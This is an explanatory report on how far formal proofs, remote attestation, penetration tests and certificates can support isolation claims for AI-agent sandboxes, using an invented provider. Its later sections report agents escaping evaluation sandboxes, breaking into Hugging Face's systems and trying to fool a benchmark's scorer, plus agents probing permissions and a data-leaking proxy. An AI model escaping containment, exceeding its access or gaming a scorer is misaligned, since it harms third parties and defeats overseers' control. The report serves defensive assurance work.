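When AWS released the engine, it said it planned to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs. No outside reviewer appears to have published such an inspection yet. AWS has published AutoCorrode, the general library of proof tools it developed for the project. A 2026 tutorial at PLDI, a programming languages conference, also let participants work through examples from the engine, but neither the library nor the tutorial gives outsiders the whole proof.

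BlueRock has been more open with NOVA, its own small hypervisor. The source code is public, and so are the formal specification and proofs, which are on a separate branch of the project. But NOVA is still experimental, whereas AWS's engine runs customers' workloads.

An outside review of AWS's proof would be easier than its length implies. Isabelle can recheck it in about half an hour on an ordinary laptop, according to the University of Washington's *Isabelle/HOL*, a repost of an article from Amazon. Reviewers would not have to follow 330,000 lines by hand. They would need to study the parts that Isabelle cannot judge:

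- whether the observer in the theorem can see everything that a real attacker could see
- whether the list of declassified information is short enough
- whether the model of the processor is accurate
- whether AWS's machines run the code that it verified.

The exact wording of the theorem matters because AWS's summaries of it differ. Mulligan announced in December 2025 that the engine behaved as specified "for all operations". Saidi and Chong and colleagues later described narrower coverage, although the proof had grown by 70,000 lines by then. A customer who read only the announcement might think the proof already covered devices.

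### Which sandboxes benefit

Even a complete proof would help only tenants isolated by the engine AWS verified, which separates virtual machines on Graviton5 hardware. At launch, the first machine types to include it were available in four regions, three in the United States and one in Frankfurt, according to Techzine's *AWS Graviton5 available via M9g and M9gd instances*. E2B's managed sandboxes run on Google Cloud, so the proof does not apply to them.

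The proof does not cover Firecracker, which is a separate program. Wilson's slides could mislead a reader here, because just below the figures for the proof they state that AWS took "the same security-first approach" to Firecracker, which does not mean that AWS proved anything about Firecracker's code. The product names are confusing too. InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AWS launched Nitro Sandboxes, which put each workload in its own Firecracker microVM. The word "Nitro" in the name does not show that the proof covers the barrier between those microVMs.

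Suppose Corral rented one large Graviton5 virtual machine and ran twenty customers' sandboxes inside it. The engine would separate Corral's machine from those of other AWS customers, but Corral's own software would have to separate the twenty customers from one another. If Corral instead rented a Graviton5 machine for each customer, an agent that escaped its sandbox would still have to get past the verified barrier to reach another customer's data. This would cost more but improve the evidence for clause 1. It would do little for clause 2, because the agent would already have taken over a machine that Corral manages.

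The proof also does not cover what a workload does through a connection it is allowed to use. The overnight agent could leak source code through the permitted code-hosting site even if every virtual machine remained isolated. Clauses 3, 4, 6 and 7, on destinations, credentials, stopping a workload and logs, need other evidence.

### The case for proving one small part

Supporters of formal proof can accept all these limits and still argue that it removes a class of doubt that testing and review leave open. For example, Vercel confirmed that a researcher had found a way out of a virtual machine through KVM, the part of the Linux kernel on which Firecracker depends. The flaw gave an attacker control of the host and access to other tenants, according to Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* (2026). Years of testing and review had missed it, although KVM is among the most widely used and closely studied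 virtualisation software. Vercel paid the researcher $50,000, the maximum reward in its programme.

Nobody has published the technical details, so it is impossible to say whether a proof like AWS's would have prevented this flaw. Vercel's sandboxes also run on whole rented machines, where Vercel relies on KVM instead of AWS's verified engine. But if its specification and assumptions are right, a proof cannot succeed while the code it covers contains a flaw of this kind, and no number of penetration tests can give the same assurance.

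The record of seL4, a small operating-system kernel verified with the same proof assistant, supports this argument. Its developers have observed no bugs in the verified code, according to the article that the University of Washington reposted. They are reporting on their own work, and they still test the unverified parts and the assumptions they cannot formalise.

A proof of one component also reduces what testers need to cover. A tester who fails to escape an ordinary hypervisor cannot know whether the next attempt would succeed. If the hypervisor has been verified, testers can concentrate on the device code, the processor and the egress proxy, where a flaw could exist without contradicting the theorem. For the company with the overnight agent, a week of penetration testing would be better spent on those parts than on repeating calls whose behaviour AWS has already proved.

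## What can remote attestation prove to a customer?

A formal proof or product certificate applies to one version of a program, but customers of a cloud platform cannot see which version it runs. Remote attestation can partly solve this problem because the hardware signs evidence of what the machine has loaded. For an agent platform, attestation is the best available evidence that the operator cannot read the workload, which is clause 5 of the specimen claim. It is much weaker evidence about where an agent can send data, and it does not show that the agent behaves well.

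### How the exchange works

Suppose Corral, the invented provider, offers confidential sandboxes on AMD processors. The company with the overnight coding agent keeps its source code encrypted, and it wants to give the decryption key only to a sandbox that runs the software it expects. The exchange has five steps:

1. The company sends the sandbox a random number that it has never used before.
2. The sandbox generates a public key and a matching private key. It asks the processor for a signed report and supplies a hash of the random number and the public key. (A hash is a short value computed from some data, and any change to the data changes it.)
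3. A security processor on the same chip signs a report that contains this hash and a measurement of the software with which the sandbox started. The host's software cannot read the signing key.
4. The company's verifier confirms that the signature leads back to AMD and that the hash is correct. It also compares the measurement with a reference value, which is the measurement of the software the company expects.
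5. If everything matches, the company's key service encrypts the decryption key with the sandbox's public key. Only the sandbox holds the private key, so only the sandbox can unlock the source code.

The random number stops Corral from replaying an old report, and the public key stops an impostor from obtaining the decryption key by passing on a genuine sandbox's report.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the parties standard names. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published it as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than a standard. The sandbox and the processor that measures it are together the attester. The verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result, in this case by releasing the key. AMD is the endorser because it vouches for the processor's ability to produce sound evidence.

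One organisation can take several of these roles. If Corral ran the verifier and showed its customers a green tick, they would have only Corral's word that the evidence was good. A customer should therefore run the verifier itself or choose one independent of Corral.

The measurement is also a hash. In AMD's design, the security processor updates it for each page of memory that it loads into the new virtual machine:

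new measurement = H(old measurement, H(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

Each value depends on the one before, so changing a single byte or the order of the pages changes the final result. According to the Confidential.ai primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the measurement typically covers the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, initial files and startup settings. It doesn't cover code that the machine downloads later. If the agent installs a malicious package at 2 a.m. and the company requests a new report at 3 a.m., the report will have a new signature but the same measurement as at midnight.

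### What the main products measure

| Product | What the evidence describes | Whom the customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Initial memory and processor state of a virtual machine, the chip's firmware version and some platform settings | AMD, and whoever has physical control of the machine |
| Intel TDX | Initial memory of a virtual machine, plus four registers that its software can extend as it loads more | Intel, and whoever has physical control of the machine |
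| Arm CCA | Firmware and settings of the platform in one token, initial memory of the virtual machine in another | The makers of the chip and its firmware, and whoever has physical control of the machine |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Image, kernel and application of an enclave, an isolated environment attached to a rented machine | AWS |
| AWS NitroTPM | Boot software and settings of an ordinary rented machine | AWS |
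| Attested GPUs | Identity and firmware of a graphics processor | The maker of the GPU, and the maker of the processor that works with it |

The products from AMD, Intel and Arm are similar in principle. enclaive's *Attestation Report* explains that Intel's four registers let a virtual machine record software it loads after the initial firmware. *Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture Reference Attestation Token* (Frost, Fossati and Mandyam, 2026) describes how Arm's two tokens refer to each other, so that nobody can combine a good platform's token with another machine's workload. This specification is a draft that expired in September 2026.

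AWS's products differ in who vouches for the evidence. According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, the Nitro hypervisor generates an enclave's attestation document. The evidence therefore comes from the company that operates the machines, so a customer who distrusts AWS gains little from it. AWS bases its claim that its own staff have no access on the system's design, AWS's service terms and the outside review by NCC Group.

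But AWS's evidence could help Corral's customers, who mainly need protection from Corral. In September 2025 AWS launched attestation for ordinary rented machines, including some with GPUs (AWS, 2025). Before that, a firm could configure a machine to lock out its own administrators but could not prove it had. If Corral rented such machines, it could now show that they started from an image with no remote login for its engineers.

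The verifier has to check every relevant value. A virtual machine's disk may be too large to measure at launch, so AWS's *Attestable AMIs* recommends a tool that puts a hash of the disk's contents in the kernel's startup settings. The kernel then checks the disk against that hash. Secure Boot is a feature that restricts which software can start. An advisory reproduced by Mondoo, a security company, warned that on machines without it, someone with authority over the AWS account could change the startup settings to turn off the disk check, and a customer who checked only the boot program's measurement would not notice. At Corral, the person with that authority would be one of its own engineers. The tool that calculates reference values now includes the missing measurement.

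GPUs matter less for the overnight agent's sandbox than for the model the agent calls. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes a design, the Trusted Agent Platform, that encrypts data moving between a confidential virtual machine and a GPU. The paper explains that the design puts several agents in one virtual machine, so the processor's encryption would not separate them from one another. Evidence about Corral's sandbox does not cover the model provider's machines, so the provider would have to supply its own evidence.

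### How a measurement becomes useful

An AMD measurement is a string of 96 hexadecimal digits, which by itself reveals nothing about the software. If Corral built a back door into its sandbox image and supplied the matching reference value, every check would succeed. To rule this out, customers need more than the hardware can provide:

- Source code: Corral has to publish it so that outsiders can look for back doors.
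- A reproducible build: anyone who compiles the source must get exactly the same bytes, and so the same measurement. Asad and colleagues warn that a timestamp in one file is enough to prevent this.
- A public record of releases: without one, Corral could show reviewers a clean version and give a single customer a different version with its own reference value.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a deployed service that processes AI requests from Apple's devices, has such a record. When Apple announced the service in 2024, it promised to publish the software image of every production build and list each release in an append-only log. Apple can add entries to this log but can't remove them unnoticed. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's commitment that a user's device will send data only to servers that prove they run "publicly listed software". The device therefore acts as the relying party, and Apple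 can't secretly send one user's data to a server running unlisted software.

The log also lets outsiders check some of Apple's promises about its staff. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out any privileged interface that would let engineers bypass the privacy protections, even during a serious outage. Researchers can look for such an interface in the published images, which is better than relying on a rule for employees. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that Apple also released tools for inspecting releases, checking the log's consistency and running a release in a virtual machine. But Apple published source code only for selected components, and back doors are harder to find in the rest, which researchers have to study in compiled form. Users must also trust Apple's hardware. The log leaves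 a public trace of a bad release, but it does not prevent the release, and someone has to notice the trace.

Corral would find this harder than Apple does, because its customers' agents install whatever a task requires. It could log its base image and egress proxy, but not the packages an agent downloads at night. It also changes its software every few weeks, and each change produces a new reference value. Instead of checking each new value, AMD lets the customer accept any image signed with a particular key, but whoever holds the key can then approve any image, including one with a back door. Corral could require both a signature and a log entry. The IETF is still working on a common format for reference values, according to its *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, so for now Corral might need different tools for each platform.

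### What an agent platform could prove

Corral could support clause 5 well. The processor encrypts the sandbox's memory, and the sandbox encrypts its disk with a key that the company releases only after a successful check. A Corral employee with administrator rights on the host would then see encrypted data in both places. But platforms need some way to pass a customer's commands to a sandbox. If Corral's image includes a program for this, Corral's staff might still use it to read files inside the sandbox. The measurement covers the program, so reviewers of the source code could check what the program permits.

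Clause 1 gains a second safeguard. If another tenant escaped from a sandbox and took over the host, as the flaw confirmed by Vercel allowed, AMD's design should still prevent that tenant from reading the company's memory. Side channels remain possible, but AMD's signed report discloses whether two programs can run on one processor core at once, a relevant host setting that tenants ordinarily cannot see.

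The encryption does not help with clause 2, because it only protects the sandbox from the host. The measurement also does not cover the host's software, so the company could not tell from it whether Corral runs its virtual machine monitor inside a jailer.

For clause 3, Corral could run its egress proxy in a separate confidential virtual machine. The company could then confirm that the proxy from release 12 had started. If the allowlist were part of the measured image, the company could confirm the list too. If Corral loaded the list later, the proxy could add a hash of it to the signed report, but the company would be relying on the proxy's code to report the hash correctly. None of this would show that the sandbox's traffic goes through the proxy, because Corral's host software still connects the sandbox to the network.

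Attestation also would not show that the rules are adequate. Claude Cowork's first proxy was working as its designers intended when it let stolen files through to an attacker's account, so its measurement would have matched. Nor does attestation reveal flaws in the software. OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown flaw in a proxy, and a signed report taken just before the escape would have looked normal. If the overnight agent leaked the source code through the permitted code-hosting site, both the sandbox and the proxy would still pass every check.

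*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) presents a way to attest more than the software's identity. The method proves that a particular guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs or outputs, ran when the agent produced a response. The guardrail's code is public, and the hardware signs a measurement of that code together with a hash of the input and the response. A user can then be sure the operator did not skip the guardrail for that response, but the guardrail may still have missed an attack.

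*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for agents on high-performance computing clusters. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy constraints derived from its authorised job. If the constraints for the overnight job named the company's repository as the only permitted destination, a push to an attacker's repository would violate them, even on the same code-hosting site. This is closer to what the company wants to know, but the evidence would depend on the quality of the constraints and the monitoring, which someone would have to judge.

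### What outsiders gain

Remote attestation mainly protects the tenant from the operator. Third parties need protection from whatever the tenant runs, and attestation helps them only if they can demand evidence and refuse access without it. For example, a code-hosting site could accept an agent's changes only from sandboxes that use an approved proxy. Birkholz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which a company network might admit only devices that have provided acceptable evidence about their software. Under their "passport model", the sandbox would obtain a signed result from a verifier and present it to each site.

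Most sites on the internet cannot require attestation evidence, because doing so would turn away their ordinary visitors. An attacker could also run an agent on a machine that produces no evidence and use it against victims that never ask for any. The benefit is therefore greatest for services that already control who can connect, such as code hosts, model providers and companies' internal systems.

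Encryption may even leave other outsiders slightly worse off, because Corral could not inspect the memory of an agent in a confidential sandbox for signs that it was attacking them. Corral could still see the destinations and volume of the agent's traffic. It could also shut the agent down, because AMD and Intel both leave the host in control of whether a virtual machine runs, and neither promises protection against denial of service. The host's control helps with clause 6, on stopping a workload, although the company would still need Corral to act within 60 seconds.

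### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device attached to a server's memory to defeat protections in current Intel and AMD processors. The researchers extracted secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). They also showed that an attacker with such a key could make an AI workload appear to run under Nvidia's GPU protection when it had no protection. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared a few weeks earlier but worked only on an older type of memory.

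These attacks undermine the evidence as well as the encryption. Someone who holds a genuine attestation key can sign a false report, and a verifier would accept it. A customer would then release the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

Schneier (2025) relays in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker needs physical access to a server and, for TEE.fail, also control of the operating system's kernel. SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both published advisories, but according to SC Media, neither planned to issue mitigations. Both companies' threat models exclude at least some physical attacks. Intel's white paper on TDX, for example, states that TDX does not defend against the physical replay of old memory contents.

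AMD has begun to address some of these attacks. In response to an attack called BadRAM, its firmware now checks for one kind of memory tampering at startup and records the result in the signed report. But a later attack evaded that check, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026).

Shen and Qin's own attack, published in May 2026, needs no physical device. They combined firmware flaws in EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD processors, to extract the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Asad and colleagues report that AMD has patched the first flaw used in the attack. However, someone who had already extracted a chip's secret could forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring recent firmware would not protect a customer on that chip. A cautious customer could refuse to use Milan processors.

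Another precaution is to accept only chips known to be in a particular data centre, which would stop an attacker who had extracted a key from a chip bought elsewhere. Birkholz and colleagues recommend this where physical possession matters. AMD's usual reports identify the chip, but AMD also lets cloud providers use a type of key that hides the chip's identity. Customers of providers that use such a key cannot take this precaution.

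How much the physical attacks matter depends on whom the customer wants to keep out. AMD's design protects against the cloud operator's software and remote staff, but it assumes that whoever holds the machine won't tamper with it, and the operator often holds the machine. If Corral owned its servers, its staff could open one and tamper with it. If it rented them from a larger provider, its engineers would probably never have physical access, so the evidence for clause 5 would be stronger. The customer would still have to trust the larger provider's physical security, for which an audit report is better evidence than attestation.

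Because the specimen claim assumes the firmware is sound, Corral could blame AMD for a flaw like the one in Milan. A customer who wants more protection could ask Corral to name the acceptable processor generations and to withdraw the claim when researchers publish a relevant attack.

### How attestation compares with an audit report

| | Remote attestation | SOC 2 Type II audit report |
|---|---|---|
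| Subject | One machine or virtual machine | A company's controls, including people and procedures |
| Time | Software at launch, with a signature on request | A past period |
| Who checks | The customer's verifier, as often as every session | An accountant, often from samples |
| Problems it can reveal | An unexpected image, old firmware, debug mode left on | Late patches, poor control of changes, former employees with access |

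Corral's accountant inspected only a small sample of its hosts. Every night, the company's verifier would check the sandbox that receives the source code, and it could withhold the key if anything in the measurement was wrong. But it would find only faults that appear in the signed report, so it would miss an alert that nobody reads or a Corral employee who approves careless changes to the proxy.

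The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. An accountant could check who at Corral can sign a release, whether a second person reviews it, and whether every release reaches the public log. The company's verifier could then refuse to send source code to any sandbox whose measurement is missing from that log.

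## What does a test of isolation prove, and for how long?

Remote attestation can show which software a sandbox started with, but not whether that software will withstand an attacker. The direct way to find out is to test it. One successful attack refutes an isolation claim, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence because it concerns only the version, settings and attacker in that test, all of which can change within months.

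Testing can mean three things. A configuration check shows whether the promised restrictions are switched on. In a penetration test, specialists look for a way past them. In repeated trials, an automated adversary, often another AI agent, attacks the sandbox many times while the testers count the breaches.

### Checking that the restrictions are on

*sandbox-probe*, from the security consultancy ControlPlane, introduces a program that runs inside a sandbox and reports what it can reach. Among other things, it searches for Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. If a platform leaves the wrong socket visible, an agent may be able to send instructions to software outside its sandbox. ControlPlane keeps running the program to monitor changes in agent products, and publishes the results.

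The program records existing openings without trying to force new ones. Its report can also be incomplete, because a faster mode skips some directories and may miss sockets in them. To probe a coding tool, the user has to ask the agent to run the program, and ControlPlane does not yet protect against an agent that rewrites the output. An auditor should therefore run the program directly wherever the platform allows it.

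A restriction can appear in a platform's settings without being in force. GitLab, a code-hosting company, runs agents in automated jobs called flows. Its *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that a flow normally runs inside Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, which limits the files and network destinations the flow can access. If that software is missing or cannot create the sandbox, the flow runs without it by default and GitLab puts a warning in the job's log. The list of allowed destinations then has no effect, so the agent can contact any address that the underlying machine can.

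Suppose the company with the overnight coding agent ran its job this way, with an allowlist of three sites. Someone inspecting the settings, as Corral's accountant did, would find the allowlist correctly set. But the job's network might still be open because the machine lacked a permission that the sandbox needs. A check from inside the running job would reveal this by trying an address not on the list.

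GitLab has a setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes jobs fail rather than run without the sandbox. Individual projects cannot turn it off. But the setting only looks for the sandbox's command, and a project with its own software image or setup script controls which command runs, so GitLab warns that the setting cannot guarantee isolation for such projects. According to GitLab's *Security considerations*, the setup script also runs outside the sandbox, with the user's access tokens available to it. A probe that started inside the sandbox would miss that exposure.

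GitLab lets flows run unprotected by default so that work can continue, because sandboxes can interrupt it. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) records an incident in June when a change to the default agent configuration stopped flows from starting with the sandbox on. The sandbox's proxy could not handle a type of connection that the agent used. A busy team might respond to an incident like this by switching the sandbox off, and then forget to switch it back on. Configuration checks are quick enough to run at the start of every job, which would catch a sandbox left off by mistake.

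### What specialists add

Vercel's machines would presumably have passed a configuration check even though the virtualisation software beneath them had an unknown flaw. Finding such a flaw takes specialists who study the code and change their approach as they learn.

The platform can fix a flaw that testers find, but if they find nothing, the value of the result depends on their skill, how long they worked and their starting position. If they spent a month with administrator rights inside a sandbox on release 12 and found nothing, that would be useful evidence for clauses 1 and 2 of the specimen claim, which cover other tenants' data and the host. Corral's yearly test is no evidence for either clause because it did not cover the sandboxes. A customer should therefore look for the starting position, the version and the hours in the testers' report before reading its conclusion.

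To test clause 5, on the operator, the testers would have to start with an employee's administrator account on a host. Corral would have to give them that account and invite them to try to read a customer's sandbox. A customer can't arrange this test without Corral, but can ask whether anyone has done it.

Nobody can calculate a probability of escape from a penetration test that found no way out, because testers choose their attacks by judgement and not as a random sample of the attacks the platform will face.

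### How much a run of failed attacks proves

Repeated trials do produce numbers, and testing agents requires such trials because agents' behaviour varies. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* reports NVIDIA's explanation that an agent's plans can differ even when its inputs are the same. One uneventful session may therefore be luck. AI agents are also capable enough to serve as the attackers. NVIDIA (2026) notes that several frontier laboratories have reported agents breaking out of evaluation environments with inadequate controls.

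Suppose every trial has the same chance, p, of ending in a breach, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no breach in n trials is:

(1 − p)^n

If p is large, a long run without a breach is unlikely. The usual convention is to find the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95 per cent upper bound on the breach rate. For large n it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

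| Trials without a breach | 95% upper bound | Approximation, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The bound is the highest breach rate that the trials have not ruled out at this level of confidence, not an estimate of the actual rate, which could be zero. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials, and no number of trials brings it to zero.

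In the second section's example, an agent contacted no unlisted address in 500 test jobs, which puts the upper bound on the leak rate at 0.6 per cent. A company that ran ten such jobs every night could have about 22 leaks a year without contradicting the test. The word "cannot" in the specimen claim therefore needs support from something besides trials, such as a proof or the design of the network.

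### NVIDIA's twelve sessions

NVIDIA tested OpenShell, its open-source software for running agents in sandboxes, against adversaries of this kind. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports ten 30-minute sessions and two lasting two hours. In each session, "challenger" agents tried to get permission to write to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no challenger wrote to the repository.

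With twelve sessions and no unauthorised write, the bound is:

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

The result is therefore consistent with a breach in more than one in five sessions. Even this figure assumes the sessions were alike and independent, which they probably were not.

The two long sessions gave the challengers four times as long as each of the others and account for four of the nine hours in total. If the risk of a breach is constant over time, hours are a better unit than sessions. Nine hours without a breach would then give this bound for an eight-hour job like the overnight agent's:

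1 − 0.05^(8/9) ≈ 0.93

The experiment provides almost no evidence about an agent that works all night. The risk may not be constant, since an agent might run out of ideas after 20 minutes or need three hours to find one that works.

The bound is weaker still if the sessions were not independent. If all twelve used the same challenger model with the same instructions, they may have repeated much the same attack. If they provided only as much information as four independent sessions, the bound would rise to 53 per cent. If every session was a copy of the first, n would be 1 and the bound would be 95 per cent.

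Decisions within a session are not independent, because a challenger can use each refusal to shape its next request. So although none of the 416 decisions led to a write, treating each as a separate trial would not justify a bound of 0.7 per cent. The decisions are more informative about the reviewer: one mistake in 416 would give an upper bound of about 1.1 per cent on its error rate if the decisions were independent.

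OpenShell's final check stopped the mistaken approval, but that is the only reported case in which the check was tested. Biometric Update also describes the approved proposal as malformed. If OpenShell rejected it for that reason, a well-formed proposal with the same write access might have taken effect.

The bound also applies only to the adversary that NVIDIA used. A stronger model, or a person who knew OpenShell's code, might succeed where these challengers failed. Running the same challengers against a deliberately weakened version of the policy would be an inexpensive improvement. If they failed to exploit the known weakness, their failure against the real policy would be weak evidence that it is secure.

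Finally, the experiment covered a narrow part of the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes a feature that lets an agent request a change to its network rules after OpenShell refuses it something. The feature is off by default, and a developer decides on each request from outside the sandbox. The experiment seems to have tested a similar process with an AI in the developer's place. It is fair evidence that a second check behind the AI reviewer is worthwhile, but it doesn't show whether an agent could escape the sandbox through the kernel. It also gives little support to NVIDIA's statement, reported in Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents*, that its platform could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

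NVIDIA has a better method than running more sessions for questions as precise as whether an agent can write to one repository. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces logic solvers for reasoning about changes in an agent's permissions. A solver can check whether a proposed policy would allow any write to the repository, without waiting for a challenger to find one. As with AWS's proof, the reliability of the answer depends on how accurately the system is described to the solver.

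### Where the formula fits and where it doesn't

The formula treats a breach as a chance event, like the occasional failure of a component. It works fairly well for Clause 6, which gives the tenant 60 seconds to stop a workload. If Corral tried to stop 300 sandboxes under heavy load and all of them stopped in time, it could report a failure rate below 1 per cent in those conditions.

An escape from a sandbox is different because a flaw in the virtual machine monitor either exists or doesn't, and an attacker who has learned to exploit it can do so again on every machine with the same software. A platform could pass 3,000 trials of clause 1 in March, and one well-informed attacker could succeed on every attempt in April. For clauses 1 and 2, the variety of trials therefore matters more than the number.

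Developers can also use automated attacks to check that old problems stay fixed. Red Hat's *Beyond container boundaries* describes running Garak, an open-source attack tool, against agent configurations as part of routine software testing. Garak tries known attack patterns on the agent's behaviour, so a pass shows mainly that a recent change has not brought back a familiar weakness. It does not show how strong the microVM is.

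### How long the result lasts

A test result applies only to the version of the software tested, and agent platforms change quickly. GitLab's *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* describes a change that lets flows write to the machine's temporary directory. GitLab's current documentation lists that permission, so a probe report from before the change would no longer be accurate. NVIDIA launched OpenShell 0.1.0 in September 2026. A release on 27 October prevented its control server from starting without authentication, and Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* lists version 0.1.7 on 3 November. The twelve sessions cannot show how these later versions behave.

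Certification schemes handle the passage of time and changes in the product in very different ways.

| Evidence | When someone checks again | What happens when the platform changes |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | Usually every year | The report remains in use, perhaps with a letter from the company about the change |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Every year, with full renewal after three | The certificate normally continues, and the company manages the change under its own procedures |
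| Common Criteria certificate | Within five years under the EU scheme | The certificate does not cover the new version until the certification body reviews a minor change or a laboratory evaluates a major one |
| FedRAMP 20x certification | Between assessments, largely by automated checks | The provider gives notice of significant changes |
| Specimen claim | Every 90 days | The claim lapses if the host kernel, the virtual machine monitor or the egress proxy changes |

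Some of the evidence in an annual audit report can be more than a year old when the report arrives. For example, some of the accountant's observations in Corral's report could have been 15 months old when the company received it in October 2026. PCI DSS requires a test every six months, so the gaps between tests are shorter.

A Common Criteria certificate covers only the version that was evaluated. This protects buyers from relying on a result for different software, but a platform that patches often will soon be running a version its certificate doesn't cover. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can remain valid through three years of changes, but it isn't evidence that the sandbox stayed isolated throughout that time.

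FedRAMP comes closest to keeping up with how often a cloud service changes. Under what it calls persistent validation, the provider keeps checking its security indicators after the assessor has left. This keeps the results current, but it doesn't make a shallow check more thorough. The change notices also have a gap, because FedRAMP would ordinarily class a patch to the host's kernel as routine maintenance rather than a significant change. Under the specimen claim, that patch would end the guarantee until someone had repeated the tests.

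If that rule forced a company to pay specialists after every patch, the company might patch less often, even though most patches make a sandbox safer. Corral could instead run its configuration checks and automated attacks on each new release before customers use it, and bring in specialists for penetration tests every few months or after a major redesign. A new claim for each release would then cost little, as long as it gave the date of the last penetration test and the version tested.

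### The attacker changes too

Even if Corral changed nothing, a test result would lose value as attackers improved. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures part of this improvement. It asks AI models to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained computer systems, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each task. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

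According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate three months earlier had been eight months. Over a year, a doubling time of 4.7 months means:

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

At that rate, 16 minutes would become about an hour and a half within a year. The length would grow by half during the specimen claim's 90 days, and about ninefold during the 15 months between the oldest evidence in Corral's audit report and the day the customer reads the report. AISI stresses that the curve describes past results and is not a forecast. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the AI safety firm Lyptus Research found a somewhat slower doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, the length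 would still quadruple in a year.

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than AISI's trend. The margin is hard to estimate because both succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, and only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more. AISI is unsure whether the two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

This does not mean that an escape from a sandbox became six times as likely. AISI calls its set of tasks "narrow", and every task contains a weakness for the model to find. A well-maintained microVM might have no weakness within reach, and then a better attacker would be no more likely to escape. If it does have one, the risk could rise far more than sixfold. A model that can manage only 16-minute tasks is very unlikely to exploit a flaw that takes an expert ten hours, but a model that handles ten-hour tasks reliably is much more likely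 to succeed.

AISI also tests models on longer attacks against two simulated company networks. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack on one network in six of ten attempts and on the other in three of ten. These networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them, so the results do not measure the chance of breaking out of a sandbox either.

They do show that a report on repeated trials should record the exact version of the model and how many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, the attacker could use. "Tested with Mythos Preview" would be too vague, because the earlier version had the same name but had not completed both simulated networks. AISI limits each task in its narrow set to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. It allows up to 100 million on the simulated networks and finds that performance would probably still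 improve beyond that. A platform that set a low limit for its automated attackers could pass its test and still fail against a more patient attacker.

Developers restrict access to their strongest models or add safeguards, which keeps many attackers from using them, but only temporarily. AISI found that a leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the frontier by four to seven months on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. If Corral tested its sandboxes with the best model available today, any attacker might be able to run a roughly equal model privately in half a year, well before a one-year certificate expired. The specimen claim lasts only 90 days, which is shorter than that gap, but it lapses early only when Corral changes its own software. Corral could add a condition that it repeats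 its automated trials whenever a developer releases a markedly stronger model, and withdraws the claim if the new model gets through.

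## Which failures of agents do existing certificates leave out?

In 2026, AI agents from four developers escaped the test environments meant to contain them and broke into other companies' systems. The major certification schemes have controls for some of what went wrong, such as an internet connection that someone left open. They have no control for hundreds of agents working together, and they do little to protect the companies whose systems the agents entered.

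All four cases occurred during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer tells a model to hack a practice target. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a commercial coding agent would attack anyone. But the test environments depended on much the same things as agent platforms, including containers, network rules, a package service and outside suppliers.

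### The incidents

The most serious case began in OpenAI's research environment. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, in containers with no direct internet access. They installed software through an internal package service that many sandboxes shared. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through this service, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

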